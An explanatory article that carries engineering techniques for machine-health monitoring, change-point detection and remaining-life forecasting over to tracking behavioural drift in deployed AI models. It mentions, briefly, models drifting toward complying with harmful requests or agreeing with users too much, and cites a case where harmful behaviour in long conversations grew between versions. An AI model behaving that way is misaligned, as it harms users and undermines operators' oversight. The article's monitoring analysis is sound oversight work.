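# Detecting gradual drift in the behaviour of deployed AI models before it becomes failure

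## Machine-health monitoring and what it would mean for an AI model

Machine-health monitoring is a branch of engineering that tracks the condition of equipment while it runs, so its owners can repair it before it breaks down. Engineers use it on bearings, turbines, pumps and batteries. They turn sensor readings into a measure of wear, set an alarm on that measure and, in favourable cases, estimate how much longer the equipment will last.

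Operators of AI models face a similar problem. A chatbot or coding assistant stays in service for months, while its maker updates it and its users change what they ask of it. Over that time it may start to refuse fewer harmful requests, or to agree with users more often than it should. Behavioural drift is a change like these in how often a deployed AI system behaves in a given way. It can be sudden, or so slow that no single day's figures look unusual. Engineers designed many of their monitoring tools to detect slow decline in machines, so those tools are a natural place to start. They may not suit AI models, however, because software has no moving parts to wear out.

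### One bearing, from sensor to repair

*Machinery health prognostics* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes four steps in forecasting machine failures, which come before a decision about maintenance: collecting data, building a health indicator, dividing the machine's life into stages and predicting how much life remains.

A rolling bearing supports a turning shaft on balls or rollers that run between an inner and an outer ring. Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, studied three bearings of one type that a laboratory at Xi'an Jiaotong University had run until they failed. All three turned at 2,100 revolutions a minute under the same load, in a test that speeds up wear. They lasted 123, 161 and 158 minutes.

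The sensor, an accelerometer on the bearing's housing, recorded 1.28 seconds of vibration every minute. The normal vibration of a healthy machine dominates such recordings, so Ksoulos and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first recording, made before any damage, and subtracted its predictions from each later one. They then measured the spread of the remaining values and the strength of the vibration at about 108 cycles a second, the rate at which rolling elements pass over a flaw in the outer ring. They combined these two quantities into a health indicator, a number that engineers compute from observations to track how far a system has moved towards failure.

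The alarm limit was the indicator's mean over the first 20 minutes plus three standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually scatter around their mean). If healthy readings follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so a reading beyond the limit deserves attention. The failure threshold, the value at which the system counts as failed, is much higher. The laboratory ended each test when the vibration passed ten times its normal level.

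The figure of ten is a convention, and specialists argue about such conventions. A forecasting contest in 2012 counted a bearing as failed once its vibration exceeded 20 g, or twenty times the acceleration of gravity. *Remaining useful life prediction of rolling bearings* (2024) objects that vibration usually stays steady until shortly before the end and then changes drastically, which makes it hard to predict when it will cross the threshold. The maintenance consultant Robert Apelgren, in *Use P-F Intervals to Map, Avert Failures*, gives a different reason for moving a threshold. A car engine's temperature limit is set below the temperature that would wreck it, because nobody wants to wait for the real failure. When safety is at stake, engineers often deliberately set the threshold for failure before the point of actual breakdown.

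All three bearings had the same failure mode, a specific way of failing with a known mechanism, which was a defect in the outer ring. NASA's maintenance guide for buildings and equipment (2008) traces another failure mode, the seized bearing, back through poor lubrication, metal fatigue and surface damage to causes such as misalignment or a dirty supply of oil. Engineers use the failure mode to decide what to measure. Ksoulos and colleagues could look near 108 cycles a second only because they knew in advance which part would crack and how the crack would sound.

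The warning interval is the time between the first detectable sign of decline and failure. Engineers call it the P-F interval, from "potential" to "functional" failure. The interval depends on the instrument as much as on the machine. In Apelgren's example, vibration analysis detects a failing bearing about six months ahead, ultrasound three months ahead and heat one month ahead. Apelgren's rule of thumb is to space inspections half a warning interval apart, which leaves at least half the interval for a repair. In the laboratory, Ksoulos and colleagues' model classed bearing 1 as degraded from minute 10 and as critical from minute 80, nearly two hours and about 40 minutes before failure.

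Minute 10 falls within the period used as the baseline for the other two bearings, which was their first 20 minutes. A baseline is the earlier behaviour with which new readings are compared. If the same period had been used for bearing 1, half of its "healthy" baseline would have come from a bearing already in decline, according to the paper's own model.

Remaining useful life is the time or amount of use left before the indicator reaches the failure threshold. A single figure is of little use for planning. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bearing with 120 weeks left, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 15 weeks. A manager who saw only the 120 might think week 110 safe, although it falls within the interval. Ksoulos and colleagues trained their forecaster on bearings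 2 and 3, then used it to estimate every ten minutes how long bearing 1 had left. The forecasts were conservative, meaning too short, until about minute 80, when two thirds of the bearing's life had gone. After that they were more accurate.

The operator then has to stop the machine, order a part, or keep it running and check it more often. Once a reading passes the alert limit, NASA cuts the time between checks to between a quarter and a third of the usual interval. Apelgren advises against keeping the machine running with more frequent checks where a failure would endanger people or the environment.

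Engineers measure a bearing's condition because its age is a poor guide to when it will fail. For decades, they commonly replaced every bearing at a fixed age, which is simpler than monitoring. NASA shows the lives of thirty identical bearings run to failure on test machines, and they vary so widely that no single replacement age suits them all. In three studies that NASA cites, of airline and naval equipment among others, only 8 to 23% of failures followed a pattern related to age.

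### Small shifts and the running sum

An alarm limit of three standard deviations applies to each reading alone. It catches a large jump quickly, but a small lasting shift can stay under it for a long time, since every reading looks acceptable. Change-point detection covers the statistical methods that follow a stream of data and raise an alarm when its distribution has changed. A classic one, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It begins by restating each reading as $z_t$, the number of standard deviations by which the reading at time $t$ exceeds the baseline mean. Then it keeps a running total:

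$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Bourazas (2026), in the course *Statistical Process Control*, explains why the formula subtracts $k$ and resets the sum to zero. A plain sum of deviations wanders away from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting $k$ each time pulls the sum down, so only a lasting shift larger than $k$ keeps it rising. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative prevents a long healthy past from offsetting a new decline. The best $k$ is half the shift one wants to catch, which gives $k = 0.5$ for a shift of one standard deviation.

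Two numbers describe how well such a detector works. The average run length is the mean number of observations before it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. The SAS manual's chapter *XCHART Statement* gives an average run length of 931 for the sum above when $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. Most users also run a mirror-image sum to catch falls, and the pair raises a false alarm every 465 observations on average. The detection delay is about 10 observations for a shift of one standard deviation, 38 for half a standard deviation, and about 140 for a quarter.

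Raising $h$ makes false alarms much rarer and adds only a few observations of delay. For the one-sided sum, going from 4 to 5 to 6 lengthens the average run before a false alarm from 335 to 931 to 2,553 observations, while the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift grows from 8 to 10 to 12. The simple three-standard-deviation chart is slower on small shifts. It needs about 44 observations to catch a shift of one standard deviation, according to *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP. For shifts above two and a half standard deviations, the simple chart is faster, and Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both.

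All these figures count observations, so the time they represent depends on how often someone takes a reading. A bearing measured once a minute produces 465 observations in under eight hours. A company that tests its AI model once a week would get a false alarm about every nine years and take about ten weeks to detect a real shift. But companies seldom track just one indicator. With 100 unrelated indicators at this setting, a false alarm would occur roughly every five weeks.

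The tables assume that the shift happens at once and then stays put. Slow drift behaves differently. Suppose an indicator rises by 0.1 standard deviations a week, without any noise, from a baseline that stays fixed:

| Week | Shift so far ($z_t$) | Added to the sum ($z_t - 0.5$) | Running sum ($S_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
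| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The sum stays at zero for the first five weeks and passes 5 in week 15, when the indicator has shifted by 1.5 standard deviations. The simple chart would not raise an alarm until after week 30. With a ramp ten times slower, the running sum would raise an alarm in week 82, at a shift of only 0.82 standard deviations, so slower drift is detected at a smaller shift but after a much longer time. Bourazas writes that the change is usually dated to the first observation after the sum was last at zero. In the table that is week 6, although the drift began in week 1. These results all depend on a fixed baseline, because one that follows the data can absorb a slow ramp entirely.

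The tables also assume that readings are independent of one another and that only the mean changes, and both assumptions matter for AI systems. In one of Bourazas's examples, a detector designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations raises one every 38 when each reading retains half of the previous one's deviation. If the scatter doubles while the mean stays the same, that detector raises an alarm after about 15 observations. An engineer can therefore infer from an alarm that the stream has changed, but not how it has changed.

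### The same chain for a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they then stay fixed until somebody changes them. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as a bank's past conversations with customers. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, with instructions such as "answer briefly" or "do not give medical advice". It does not change the weights. It is part of the harness, the software around the model, which also includes the model's memory of past conversations, its settings and the tools it can call, such as a search engine.

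For such a system the engineering chain might look like this:

| Step | Bearing | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Vibration, once a minute | Answers to fixed test questions, records of real conversations, user complaints, internal activations |
| Health indicator | One number merged from two features of the vibration | A test score, a refusal rate, complaints per thousand conversations, the distance of activations from their baseline |
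| Alarm | Mean plus three standard deviations | The same rule, or a running sum |
| Failure threshold | Ten times normal vibration | A level that somebody has to choose |
| Remaining useful life | Minutes left | No standard estimate |
| Decision | Check more often, replace | Human review, return to an older version, suspension of a feature |

Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while answering a question. They are the closest equivalent to an accelerometer on a machine's housing, but customers of a commercial model usually have no access to them. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, therefore recommends starting with the visible record of prompts, responses and feedback, and treating internal signals as an optional refinement. The operator computes a score for each interaction, such as whether a human had to correct the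 answer, and applies a change-point detector to the series.

Refusal rates suit this well because they are based on counts. Suppose a company sends its model 200 harmful requests every week, and the model normally complies with 2% of them, or four requests. The company wants to know if the rate rises to 5%, or ten requests. Bourazas gives a version of the running sum for counts that replaces $k$ with a value calculated from the two rates, which here is about 6.6. Each week the company adds the number of harmful answers minus 6.6, which lowers the sum by 2.6 in a normal week and raises it by 3.4 after the change. Other detectors handle other kinds of data, including newer ones based on the mathematics of betting.

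The weak point in applying machine-health monitoring to an AI model is the assumption that observations are independent. Xie points out that consecutive interactions with a deployed model are related, because tools and feedback create loops and users adapt to earlier answers. A weekly test on fixed questions avoids much of this dependence but gives no information about what real users ask.

Language models also add noise of their own. Many of them choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an early comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the same version disagreed with itself when asked again. They found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference of that size between last month's answers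 and this month's is therefore no evidence of drift. One way to measure the noise beforehand, which *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes, is to give a model the same prompt twenty or thirty times, then repeat this with small changes of wording, and again with the model's previous answer fed back in.

### What can drift when the weights are frozen

A bearing wears because it runs. A model does not. Its weights are the same numbers after the millionth answer as before the first, and no amount of use wears them down. When the behaviour of a deployed system changes, the cause lies in one or more of four places:

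- New weights. The maker has fine-tuned the model or replaced it with another one.
- A changed harness. Somebody has edited the system prompt, added a tool, changed a setting or altered how the memory works.
- Changed users or inputs. Different people use the system, or the same people ask for different things, or the documents it searches have changed.
- Accumulated context or memory. A long conversation, or notes that an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) has stored from earlier work, now forms part of what the model reads before it answers.

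Only the first involves the weights. A customer may be unable to rule it out, because providers can release a new version under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one unchanged name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

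Even if the weights are truly frozen, the other three causes remain, and they can act slowly. If a shopping assistant becomes popular with teenagers, a growing share of its conversations may be about dieting. An agent's notes may fill with shortcuts that worked once. The outside world also changes, so an answer about who holds a public office can become wrong after an election even though the model still gives the same answer. Xie treats all of these as possible sources of drift, along with the refusal policy, which a company may change for good reasons without telling the team that monitors the refusal rate.

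An operator can make part of the diagnosis by elimination. They can keep a copy of the harness from the first day, with an empty memory, and use it to put the same test questions to the model every week. If the results hold steady while complaints rise, new weights are an unlikely cause, and the operator can investigate the live harness, the memory or the users. Engineers cannot isolate the wear in a bearing this way, and a customer who sees only the finished product cannot run the test on a model.

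### Noticing, judging, forecasting

*From Corrective and Preventive Maintenance to Prognostics* (Apeiranthitis, Drosos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes diagnosis, which means working out what went wrong, from prognosis, which means predicting when the machine will fail. Both assume that someone has already noticed a change. For AI models, it helps to separate three tasks, from easiest to hardest: noticing that something changed, telling whether the change is harmful, and forecasting when it will become a failure.

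Detecting drift is a statistical problem, and the running sum is a reasonable way to solve it, needing only a baseline and a realistic estimate of the noise. For AI systems, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a simple measure, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a human. This makes silent changes of policy visible, but a measure that compares only consecutive versions can miss slow drift. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of three versions of a model that correctly urge a patient to call for medical help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time, and counts a difference of more than ten percentage points as a shift. That rule easily catches the fall to 20%. But if each version were compared only with the previous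 one, a model that lost nine points with every update would never trigger the rule, even though it would be down 45 points after five updates.

Deciding whether a change is harmful requires a standard of harm, which statistics cannot supply. *RADE* states that a nonzero difference between versions is not in itself a failure, since an update may improve outcomes. If the refusal rate in real conversations falls from 12% to 8%, the model may have started to help with dangerous requests, but it may also have stopped turning away nurses who ask about drug doses, or fewer people may be asking for dangerous things. More vibration in a bearing is always bad, but for a model someone has to read the conversations behind the number or build the judgement into the indicator from the start, as the fictional company above did by sending only requests that a model ought to refuse.

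Forecasting is much more demanding because it requires a failure threshold, an indicator that moves well before the failure, and some reason to expect the indicator to keep moving the same way. Engineers get that reason from physics. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) describes health indicators that run from 0 (healthy) to 1 (failed) and are constrained to move in only one direction, because processes such as crack growth do not reverse. Ksoulos and colleagues likewise ruled out any return to a healthier state. But a language model can quickly return to a healthier state when its developer restores an earlier version. It can also get worse between one request and the next when a bad update goes live, which leaves no warning interval. Forecasts are more likely to work where the change builds up in steps, as it can during repeated fine-tuning or in an agent's growing memory.

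The other obstacle is a shortage of records from systems that ran to failure, which are needed to learn how a decline unfolds. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) notes that such records are scarce even in industry, since owners rarely let equipment run until it breaks. Copies of a model do little to fill the gap, because they share the same weights and a bad update reaches all of them together, whereas each bearing wears out separately. In tests by Ksoulos and colleagues, the indicator took a different path each time, even though the bearing type, load, speed and failure mode were the same.

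## Aircraft parts, ageing software and frozen prediction models: when remaining life can be forecast

Physical wear gives engineers a reason to expect a bearing's decline to continue, but wear is neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting remaining useful life. In 1991 a rounding error in a missile battery's clock made the battery lose accuracy at such a regular rate that simple division would have given the hour at which it stopped working. Airlines had already found that, for most types of aircraft part, age did not help predict when a part would fail.

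### The first time a path reaches the threshold

Remaining life ends when the indicator first touches the threshold, a moment that statisticians call a first hitting time. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review the models that describe it. If $X(t)$ is how far the indicator has moved $t$ weeks from now, and the threshold lies a distance $d$ away, the remaining life is

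$$T = \inf\{t \ge 0 : X(t) \ge d\}$$

which means the earliest time at which $X(t)$ is at least $d$. The simplest useful path combines a steady trend with noise:

$$X(t) = \mu t + \sigma B(t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, or average movement per week, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. $B(t)$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at zero. Its change over $t$ weeks follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of $t$.

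At the moment of crossing, the path stands exactly at $d$, so $d = \mu T + \sigma B(T)$. The noise averages out to zero at that moment, which leaves $\mu$ times the mean of $T$ equal to $d$. The variance follows because $T$ differs from $d/\mu$ by exactly $\sigma B(T)/\mu$, and the variance of $B(T)$ equals the average time the path has been running:

$$E[T] = \frac{d}{\mu}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\cdot\frac{d}{\mu} = \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\mu^3}$$

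Suppose a company tracks an indicator of harmful answers that is 20 points below its failure threshold and rises by an average of 2 points a week, with $\sigma = 3$. The mean remaining life is 20/2 = 10 weeks. The variance is 20 × 9 / 8 = 22.5, so the standard deviation is about 4.7 weeks. Remaining life follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, which is lopsided. The indicator has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold within 9 weeks, about a 10% chance of crossing within 5, and a 4% chance of taking longer than 20. A team that will accept at most a 10% chance of acting too late therefore has to act by week 5, half the mean remaining life.

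The forecast dissolves as the drift gets smaller. With the same distance and the same noise:

| Drift (points a week) | Mean remaining life (weeks) | Standard deviation (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 107 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 424 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

Halving the drift doubles the mean time to reach the threshold but multiplies the standard deviation by 2.8. When drift is below 0.45 points a week, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and the forecast is of little use for planning. Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, points out that both quantities become infinite at zero drift. A path without drift still reaches the threshold eventually, and in this example half of such paths do so within about 98 weeks, but some take so long that the average is infinite.

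If the indicator tends to move away from the threshold, it may never reach it. Lee and Whitmore give the probability that it ever does as $\exp(-2d|\mu|/\sigma^2)$, which is 11% for a drift of half a point a week in the safe direction. They relate this case to patients cured by treatment and couples who never divorce.

All these figures depend on knowing the drift. In practice the company has to estimate it from past readings, and after $n$ weeks the standard error of that estimate is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. After nine weeks it is 1 point a week. The company could then easily estimate a true drift of 2 as anything from 0 to 4, so its forecast could range from five weeks to never. More frequent readings would not help, because in this model the estimate depends only on the first and last values. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take 225 weeks.

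The forecast also depends on the type of path assumed. Lee and Whitmore describe the gamma process, which can only move one way and so suits damage that never heals. A Brownian path can also move back, and *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) recommends it for human health for that reason. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process tends to return to a fixed level. A model's refusal rate might well behave like this, varying around a stable value from month to month. Extending its latest decline in a straight line would then predict a failure that might be very unlikely.

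The same mathematics can be applied to more than machines. Lee and Whitmore cite Lancaster's 1972 model of how long industrial strikes last, in which $X(t)$ is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when it reaches zero. Other researchers have used first hitting times to model hospital stays and stock prices. These models can describe well how durations vary across many strikes or patients without giving a precise end date for any one of them.

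The degradation that causes failure often can't be observed directly. Singpurwalla distinguishes this hidden degradation from a visible marker of it, such as the length of a crack or the number of certain immune cells in a patient with HIV. The marker helps to predict failure only if the two move together. A company can use its model's score on a fixed set of harmful requests as a marker, but it needs evidence that the score moves with the harm that real users encounter.

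### Records of whole lives

A single unit seldom supplies enough data to estimate its own drift, so engineers also use data from similar units. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) models each unit in a fleet as following its own decline curve, with added noise, and draws the curves' parameters from one distribution shared by the whole fleet. A forecaster who has seen many units run to failure knows that distribution before the next unit starts, and uses the new unit's readings to narrow the range of curves it may be following. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) describes the result as a probability curve. For a unit still working at time 150, for example, the curve gives the chance of failure within any further period, and a band around it shows the uncertainty that remains given the data.

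Saxena and colleagues at NASA released the best-known public records of this kind in 2008. They simulated turbofan engines, the type that powers most airliners. In the simplest of their four sets, 100 engines start with slightly different amounts of wear, develop a fault in the high-pressure compressor and run until they fail. Each flight yields 21 sensor readings. The records of another 100 engines stop before failure, and the task is to estimate how many flights each engine has left.

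Those conditions make forecasting easier. The engines share a design, and every training record continues until the engine fails. In the simplest set, the engines also share a failure mode and operating conditions. Nemani and colleagues, who use turbofan engines as a test case, note that forecasters outside the laboratory often have to extrapolate to operating conditions that the records do not cover.

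Airline maintenance records were less encouraging. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a study sponsored by the US Department of Defense, Nowlan and Heap (1978) drew on United Airlines' experience to examine how the failure rate of each type of aircraft item changed with age. Only 11% of types might benefit from an age limit. In 4%, the failure rate followed the textbook "bathtub curve", high at first, then low, then high again in old age. In 2% it stayed level and then rose, and in 5% it climbed slowly with no clear point at which wear set in. The remaining 89% would not benefit from an age limit, and most of these had their highest failure rate when new.

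Later data also show that only 3 to 4% of components follow the bathtub curve, according to Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, which covers studies by United, by Broberg in 1973 and by the Navy in 1982. Nowlan and Heap concluded that a maintenance policy based only on a maximum age would have little or no effect on the failure rate, whatever age was chosen, according to WBDG, the Whole Building Design Guide. Airlines had long assumed that more frequent overhauls meant fewer failures.

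The items that did wear out with age were mostly simple ones with one dominant failure mode, such as tyres and brake pads. A complex item can fail in many ways. Lee and Whitmore give each cause its own time to failure and take the shortest of these times as the item's life. When an item has dozens of parts with different lives and replacement dates, its overall failure rate can end up hardly changing with age. If the rate is exactly constant, a unit that has run for 10,000 hours has the same expected remaining life as a new one.

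A part's condition can help forecast failure even when its age does not, because a crack may start at an unpredictable age but then grow predictably. The same distinction applies to AI models. A rule such as "retrain every six months" is an age limit, and it makes sense only if failures become more common with age. Airlines found such rules least useful for complex systems with many failure modes.

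### When a forecast changes what happens

Forecasting remaining life may not be worthwhile even with a good indicator and a full set of records. Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer (2019) argue in *Rethinking System Health Management* that such forecasts are useful only for a limited class of systems. They first consider systems that nobody steers during operation, such as bridges or power generators.

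In one example, a system starts with a health of 1 and loses 0.05 in each time step, so it should last 20 steps. A second model of the same system adds a one-in-five chance of losing twice as much in each step, which cuts the expected life to 16.7 steps. The gap of 3.3 steps exceeds the example's tolerance of one step. It falls below one step only when a quarter of the system's health remains, with about five steps left. If a step is a second, that is enough time for an automatic emergency response but not for a repair.

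A forecast is thus of little use when a decline is fast. If pressure in a rocket's fuel tank rises quickly, the escape system should fire as soon as the pressure passes a limit, whether the tank would burst in 10 seconds or 12. With slow declines, even an imprecise forecast can help. A bridge's owner can use a prediction that it will collapse in three years, give or take one. But systems that decline slowly produce few records that run all the way to failure. Engineers who speed up the wear in a laboratory to get more records have to show that it resembles normal wear and that they can convert test hours into years of service.

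Balaban and colleagues go further for systems under active control. One of their examples is a lunar rover on a six-hour climb. After two hours, a motor has warmed from its normal 20°C to 60°C, and at 80°C it risks permanent damage. A conventional forecast gives the motor one more hour, but four hours of climbing remain, so the rover should turn back. If it instead alternates two hours of driving with an hour's rest, the motor cools each time and the rover reaches the top after eight hours. The one-hour forecast was correct only if the rover kept driving without a rest.

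A related problem arises when the forecaster has to guess later decisions. Suppose the rover has 1,100 watt-hours in its battery and can pass a crater on the left or the right. The left route uses 840 on average. The right route includes a later turn, and a forecaster who treats that turn as a coin toss gets an average of 875 and chooses left. But the rover would see the ground ahead before choosing its turn, which lowers the right route's average to 800. If the terrain is difficult on both sides, the left route needs 1,200 watt-hours and the rover runs out of power, while the right route needs 1,000 and leaves 100 to spare.

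Balaban and colleagues conclude that forecasts of remaining life are "not meaningful" for actively controlled systems. That seems too strong. Somebody has to know that a motor will overheat within an hour before they can decide to rest it, and the paper's own decision method predicts what each possible action would do to the system. Their examples do show that remaining life depends on what people do next. A forecast estimates when the system will fail if nobody intervenes, and a good one will often lead people to intervene and prevent or delay the failure.

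A commercial AI model is a controlled system, because its developer can edit the system prompt, restore an earlier version or retrain it within days of a bad reading. Records of past models therefore mix decline with repair, which makes them a poor guide to how a model would decline if left alone. Balaban and colleagues mention a similar problem in engineering, where designers who understand a failure mode well enough to forecast it may redesign the part to remove it, making the forecasting model obsolete.

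### A clock error that grew by the hour

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery stationed there to stop such attacks did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), traces the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran.

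After the Patriot's radar first detects a missile, its computer predicts where the missile will be next and looks only inside that area, the "range gate". The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer then converted to a form it could use in the calculation. Its storage registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the count. GAO gives the effect on the tracking of a Scud:

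| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli operators had measured a shift of 20% of the range gate after eight hours, and Patriot officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift is proportional to running time, so it grows by 2.5 percentage points an hour and reaches 50% after 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. In the drift formula, $\mu$ is 2.5, $d$ is 50 and $\sigma$ is practically zero, so the mean remaining life at start-up is 20 hours, with practically no variance.

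Nothing in the Patriot had worn out, and a restart of 60 to 90 seconds set the clock back to zero and restored full accuracy. Engineers could forecast the failure because they could read its mechanism from the program, the error grew at a constant rate and the failure threshold had a definite meaning. With a bearing, the mechanism is known less exactly, the rate is less constant and the threshold is less clearly defined.

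Army officials received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and could have used it to calculate how long a Patriot battery could safely run. They confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but did not calculate the limit. They assumed that users would not keep their systems on long enough to reach it, since designers had expected the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

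GAO also reports that the Patriot had no built-in performance recorder, and that American commanders decided against external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. The Israelis used external recorders, which revealed the problem.

Programmers know many slower versions of this fault. In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas argued that programs decline over the years because their owners fail to adapt them to changing needs, or because people who do not understand the original design keep changing them. A year later, Huang, Kintala, Kolettis and Fulton dealt with decline within a single run in *Software Rejuvenation*. For example, a program that fails to release memory it no longer needs may eventually run out. They proposed stopping the program at a planned time, cleaning up its internal state and restarting it. This causes some downtime, so whether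 it is worthwhile depends on how the harm from that downtime compares with the harm from a crash.

Like a crack, a memory leak has a direction, a rate and a limit, so an operator can estimate when memory will run out. The rate depends on how heavily people use the program, so hours of work may measure its age better than calendar days. In Lee and Whitmore's models, time can stand for running time or accumulated use. An AI agent whose stored notes fill up as it works may decline in a similar way, and an operator can clear the notes. But a restart does not help a program or model that has stayed the same while the world around it changed.

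### Prediction models left as they were

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) examined this kind of decline in small prediction models. It defined a model's age as the time since its last training and tested four standard types: a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a set of trees that correct one another's errors, and a small neural network. The models predicted the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the next day's price of 11 stocks. With four model types and 32 datasets, there were 128 pairs of model and data.

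For each pair, Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a date at random, trained the model on data from the year before, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. They then divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training, so 1 meant no loss of accuracy and 2 meant the error had doubled. They kept only pairs in which the model predicted well at the start, and chose data without abrupt changes, since a loss of accuracy after a sudden change would surprise no one.

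Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper gives no numerical cut-off for what counts as a decline and the pairs are far from independent. All four model types used the same 32 datasets, 26 of which concerned American flights or stocks. The experiment is still good evidence that frozen models often lose accuracy even when a plot of the data looks stable.

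The shapes of decline matter more for forecasting. Some errors grew slowly and steadily, as the drift formula assumes, and others hardly changed for years. A neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then got rapidly worse, while a linear regression on the same dataset stayed accurate throughout. In other pairings of model and dataset, the typical error remained low but the spread widened, and the worst predictions became much worse. Errors also clustered around a few separate values, or rose and fell in a yearly cycle. In one network this cycle was stronger after training on three months of weather than on a full year.

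Each shape causes a different forecasting problem. If a model's error stays flat for a year, its estimated drift is near zero, so the formula predicts an almost unlimited life until the model breaks. A yearly cycle produces an apparent trend every few months that then reverses. An operator who tracks only the average error will miss a widening spread.

Vela and colleagues argue that this "AI aging" differs from change in the data, and that its true causes lie in the models. The first claim needs qualifying, because frozen weights do not change. If the inputs and their relation to the right answers kept exactly the same distribution, a model's expected error could not grow. Something in the data must therefore have changed, even if a plot of the target shows no break. The experiment does show that the same change degrades some models much more than others, so an operator who watches only the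 incoming data cannot tell how much accuracy a particular model has lost.

The errors of these models were also easier to measure than a chatbot's. Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's temperature once that temperature is recorded, but a company gets no later measurement that shows whether its chatbot was right to refuse a request.

### Survival curves for AI models

Vela and colleagues came closest to measuring a model's lifetime in this experiment when they graphed the chance that a model of a given age still has less than double its original error. They did this for two datasets, and the chance fell at different speeds for different model types. The graph looks like the survival curves that doctors use for patients, which plot the share of a population still alive at each time. Unlike a survival curve, however, it can rise, because models can become accurate again when a season returns.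 A true survival curve would have to count each model as failed from the first time its error doubled, even if it later improved.

*AI Asset Survival in the Age of Exponential Tech* (Kundalia and Kavida, 2025) proposes survival curves for AI models in general business use. The curve $S(t)$ is the probability that a model still performs acceptably at time $t$. A company would choose a minimum performance, such as a certain accuracy for a fraud detector, and estimate the curve from past models, monitoring logs and outside conditions. It could then schedule retraining before the curve falls steeply. The proposal covers only specialised models that a company runs itself, and the paper illustrates it with a conceptual curve. To make forecasts this way, a company would have to decide what counts as one unit, what counts as a failure and which units belong to the same population.

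In a forecast of remaining life, a bearing is clearly one unit, but the unit for a language model might be the weights, the weights together with their harness, or a single agent with its own memory. A thousand copies share the same weights, so they provide only one observation of a fault in the weights, but closer to a thousand of a fault in each agent's own memory. A product whose system prompt changes every week might count as a new unit each time, so no unit would last long enough to show a decline. Vela and colleagues avoided the problem by training each small model thousands of times with different starting dates, which no company could do with a large language model. Many of those small models, however, shared most of their training data.

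The definition of failure is just as unsettled. Kundalia and Kavida include "relative degradation", in which a model gets no worse but a better one appears. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that its successors made uncompetitive within a few years. This definition makes sense for budgeting, but for safety it conflates becoming outdated with becoming dangerous, which are unrelated.

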